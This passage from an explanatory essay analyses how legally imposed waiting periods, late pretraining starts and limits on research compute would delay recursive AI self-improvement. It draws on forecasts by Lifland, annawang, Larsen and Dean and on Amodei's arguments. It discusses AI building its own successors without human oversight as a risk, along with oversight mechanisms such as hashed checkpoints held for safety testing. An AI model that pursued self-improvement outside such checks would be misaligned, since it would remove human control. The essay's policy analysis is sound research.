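The gap between the newest model and the one used for research also grows. Researchers are using the first model when the second is ready, but they are still using the fifth when the eighth is ready, because the sixth and seventh are still in their delay period. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, similarly argues that as progress speeds up, the same number of days between a company's internal and public models represents a larger difference in capability.

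There is also a rough formula for the total delay. If research is getting faster by 1% a day, a model that is 14 days old does research about 14% more slowly than the newest one would. The developer therefore loses 0.14 days every day. Adding up these losses over the whole acceleration gives

delay ≈ length of wait × ln(how many times faster research has become)

This formula works for short waits and frequent, small improvements. The delay equals one wait when research has become 2.7 times as fast, and two waits when it has become 7.4 times as fast. Lifland's median delays for the 14-day wait are about one wait at the first milestone and two at the second. The 37-day delay to superintelligence would correspond to a 14-fold speed-up. The formula overstates the effect of long waits, because accelerating research was speeding up by fewer steps a day two months ago than it is now. This may be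 why the 60-day wait delays superintelligence by only 2.1 times its own length, compared with 2.6 times for the 14-day wait.

### Why one late start costs little

The pretraining delay happens once, and Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime. When the run starts, it can use whatever they have found.

Take a six-month run with a fixed end date, while software efficiency improves tenfold a year. Starting six weeks late loses 23% of the training time. But six weeks of software progress raises efficiency by 30%, and

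0.77 × 1.30 = 1.00

so the finished model has the same effective compute as it would have had with an early start. The delay costs nothing here because the planned run was slightly longer than the best length, which is 5.2 months at that rate of progress.

If software improves only threefold a year, six weeks of progress adds 13% to efficiency. The model then ends up with 0.77 × 1.13 = 0.87 times the effective compute, a loss of about 13%. The developer could make up for this by extending the run by 20 days, less than half of the original delay.

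Six weeks affects a shorter run more because it is a larger part of the run. Outside estimates usually put the largest runs of 2026 at three to four months, so the three-month rows below may be closer to Anthropic's case.

| Planned run | Software progress | Effective compute on the planned end date | Extra days needed to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | tenfold a year | 100% | 0 |
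| 6 months | threefold a year | 87% | 20 |
| 3 months | tenfold a year | 70% | 21 |
| 3 months | threefold a year | 61% | 31 |

Even in the last row, the model is a month late rather than six weeks late. The real loss may be larger, because all four rows are based on the assumption that a developer gets every measured gain in software efficiency by waiting.

A delay of several weeks to one model is still much longer than two or three days. The difference arises because later training soon outweighs the training the developer missed. Consider again the developer whose first model took 100 days to train, whose cluster trains continuously and whose software doubles in efficiency every 30 days. If the developer stops all training for the first 42 days, it loses the equivalent of 71 days of training at the original efficiency, and that loss does not grow. But each day of training is worth eight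 of the original days by day 90, and 64 by day 180.

The developer is about 21 days late in reaching the capability it would have had on day 42, eight days late in reaching the level planned for day 90, and only one day late in reaching the level planned for day 180. These figures leave out feedback from the weaker model, which slows research for a while and would make the final delay somewhat longer. An estimate of two to three days looks reasonable.

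The estimate depends on research continuing at full speed. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post says Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That would slow the search for better methods, and a later training run can't easily make up the lost progress. Another commenter asks whether the delay is real, since Anthropic may have just finished pretraining other models and might have spent these weeks on post-training anyway. Outsiders can't check this without knowing the company's training schedule.

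### How an imposed wait differs from retraining

A training run and a waiting period both delay the point at which a discovery speeds up research, but only the training run occupies chips. While a finished model sits unused, the developer can use all its chips to run the previous model, carry out experiments, serve customers or train the next model.

Training can also continue during a wait. annawang (2026) suggests a rule for this in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. The developer regularly takes checkpoints from a run and sends an auditor a hash of each, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact weights. For a fixed number of days after that, it may use the checkpoint internally only for safety tests. The minimum wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90. Further training of a checkpoint's own weights doesn't count as using it, so the developer can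 go straight from pretraining to post-training while the earlier checkpoints wait.

Under such a rule, the automated researchers always work with a checkpoint of a certain age while the newest one keeps improving. The wait therefore adds less to the cycle than an equally long training stage, which has to finish before anyone has a better model.

annawang considered blocking the training of the next checkpoint as well, but rejected the idea for two reasons. Developers would have an incentive to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Researchers would also go on finding better methods while training stood still, and the developer could use all of them as soon as it resumed. This stock of unused methods, an algorithmic overhang, is what makes a late start so cheap in the examples above.

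An imposed wait is in one respect a stronger brake than training time, because a developer can use efficiency gains to shorten its training runs but not a wait set by law. If software efficiency doubled every month, the best training run would last 44 days, which is shorter than a 60-day wait. A fixed wait also sets a minimum generation time, so only a finite number of models can appear by a given date, as in Ord's analysis. Without a wait, the example in the table of eight models would produce infinitely many models before day 300.

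Gould and Bostock quote Amodei, who compares the waiting period to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that limits the speed of the reaction. The comparison fits the models, where the waiting period has a small effect at first and a larger one as the loop speeds up.

### Waiting periods and limits on research computing

The AI Futures Project prefers to slow the loop by limiting the share of a company's computing that goes to making models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. The company in their example uses 64% of its computing for this research before the limit, so the limit would cut that share more than fourfold. The company could use the freed chips for customers and safety research.

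A cut in computing of that size slows research from the first day, whereas a waiting period has little effect until models start to improve quickly. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) argue that combining the two would be best if politics were no obstacle, because the cut would slow research immediately and the waiting period would have more effect in the long term. They rate limits on computing as similar to waiting periods or slightly better, but are open to changing their minds.

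The comparison also suggests that a training run that takes chips from research would slow the loop more than a wait of equal length. A wait of two or three months that leaves every chip free delays progress by a few months, while taking away most of the research chips delays it by about a year. The modellers defined the end points differently, so the ratio between these figures is only rough.

### How uncertain the estimates are

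All these delays are model outputs, and nobody has yet observed one. Lifland describes the figures for the legal wait as medians of wide distributions. The forecasts they start from are also recent. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecast for full automation of AI research forward to 2027 after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn of possible modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn their main conclusions.

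In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) uses a variant of the model that treats research as a series of steps, in which small experiments lead to a larger test whose result may or may not be valuable in practice. Judging practical value is hard to train because there is no quick, reliable measure of success, and the forecasts are sensitive to how fast AI improves at it. If AI improves by half a standard deviation for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work arrives in February 2029. If it improves by three standard deviations, as the AI Futures Model assumes for research judgement, the date is June 2027.

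That one assumption moves the date by 20 months, several times as much as the 60- to 90-day wait does. But the size of the delay is less uncertain than the date, because many errors affect the forecasts with and without the wait in the same way. In the rough formula above, the delay grows only with the logarithm of how much faster research becomes. If research became 15 times as fast instead of 7.4 times, the delay would rise from 2 times the length of the wait to 2.7 times.

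### Amodei's case for such delays

Amodei argues that how risky AI is depends on how developers build it. They can train a model more carefully, examine its inner workings, strengthen its safeguards and hold it back if something looks wrong, but all of this takes time. He thinks AI may soon be able to build its successors without human intervention or understanding, and that it would be dangerous for any company to let it do so. Companies have used AI for years to write data filters and speed up calculations on their chips, so a complete ban on AI improving AI would also stop ordinary work. He uses a waiting period to separate that work from AI building its successors on its own.

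He does not want to stop development altogether, because he thinks that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that safe development is possible. He also hopes that responsible steps by one company will pressure others to follow, partly because they compete for the same staff. Lifland sees some of this value in the 14-day experiment, which gives Anthropic practice with a method it might later need on a larger scale.

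Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His claim is about Anthropic's position in the race, so it can be true even if dangerous capabilities arrive only days later. But he equates the delay with six weeks of lost progress, and the late-start examples suggest that Anthropic would lose less.

In an earlier essay, Amodei wrote that even "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not gain that much time. In Lifland's estimates, a 90-day wait delays the automation of white-collar work by about five months at most, so delaying it by a year would require a wait of more than seven months. The proposed agency would have the power to require a wait that long, and the AI Futures Project has discussed a nine-month rule,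 according to annawang.
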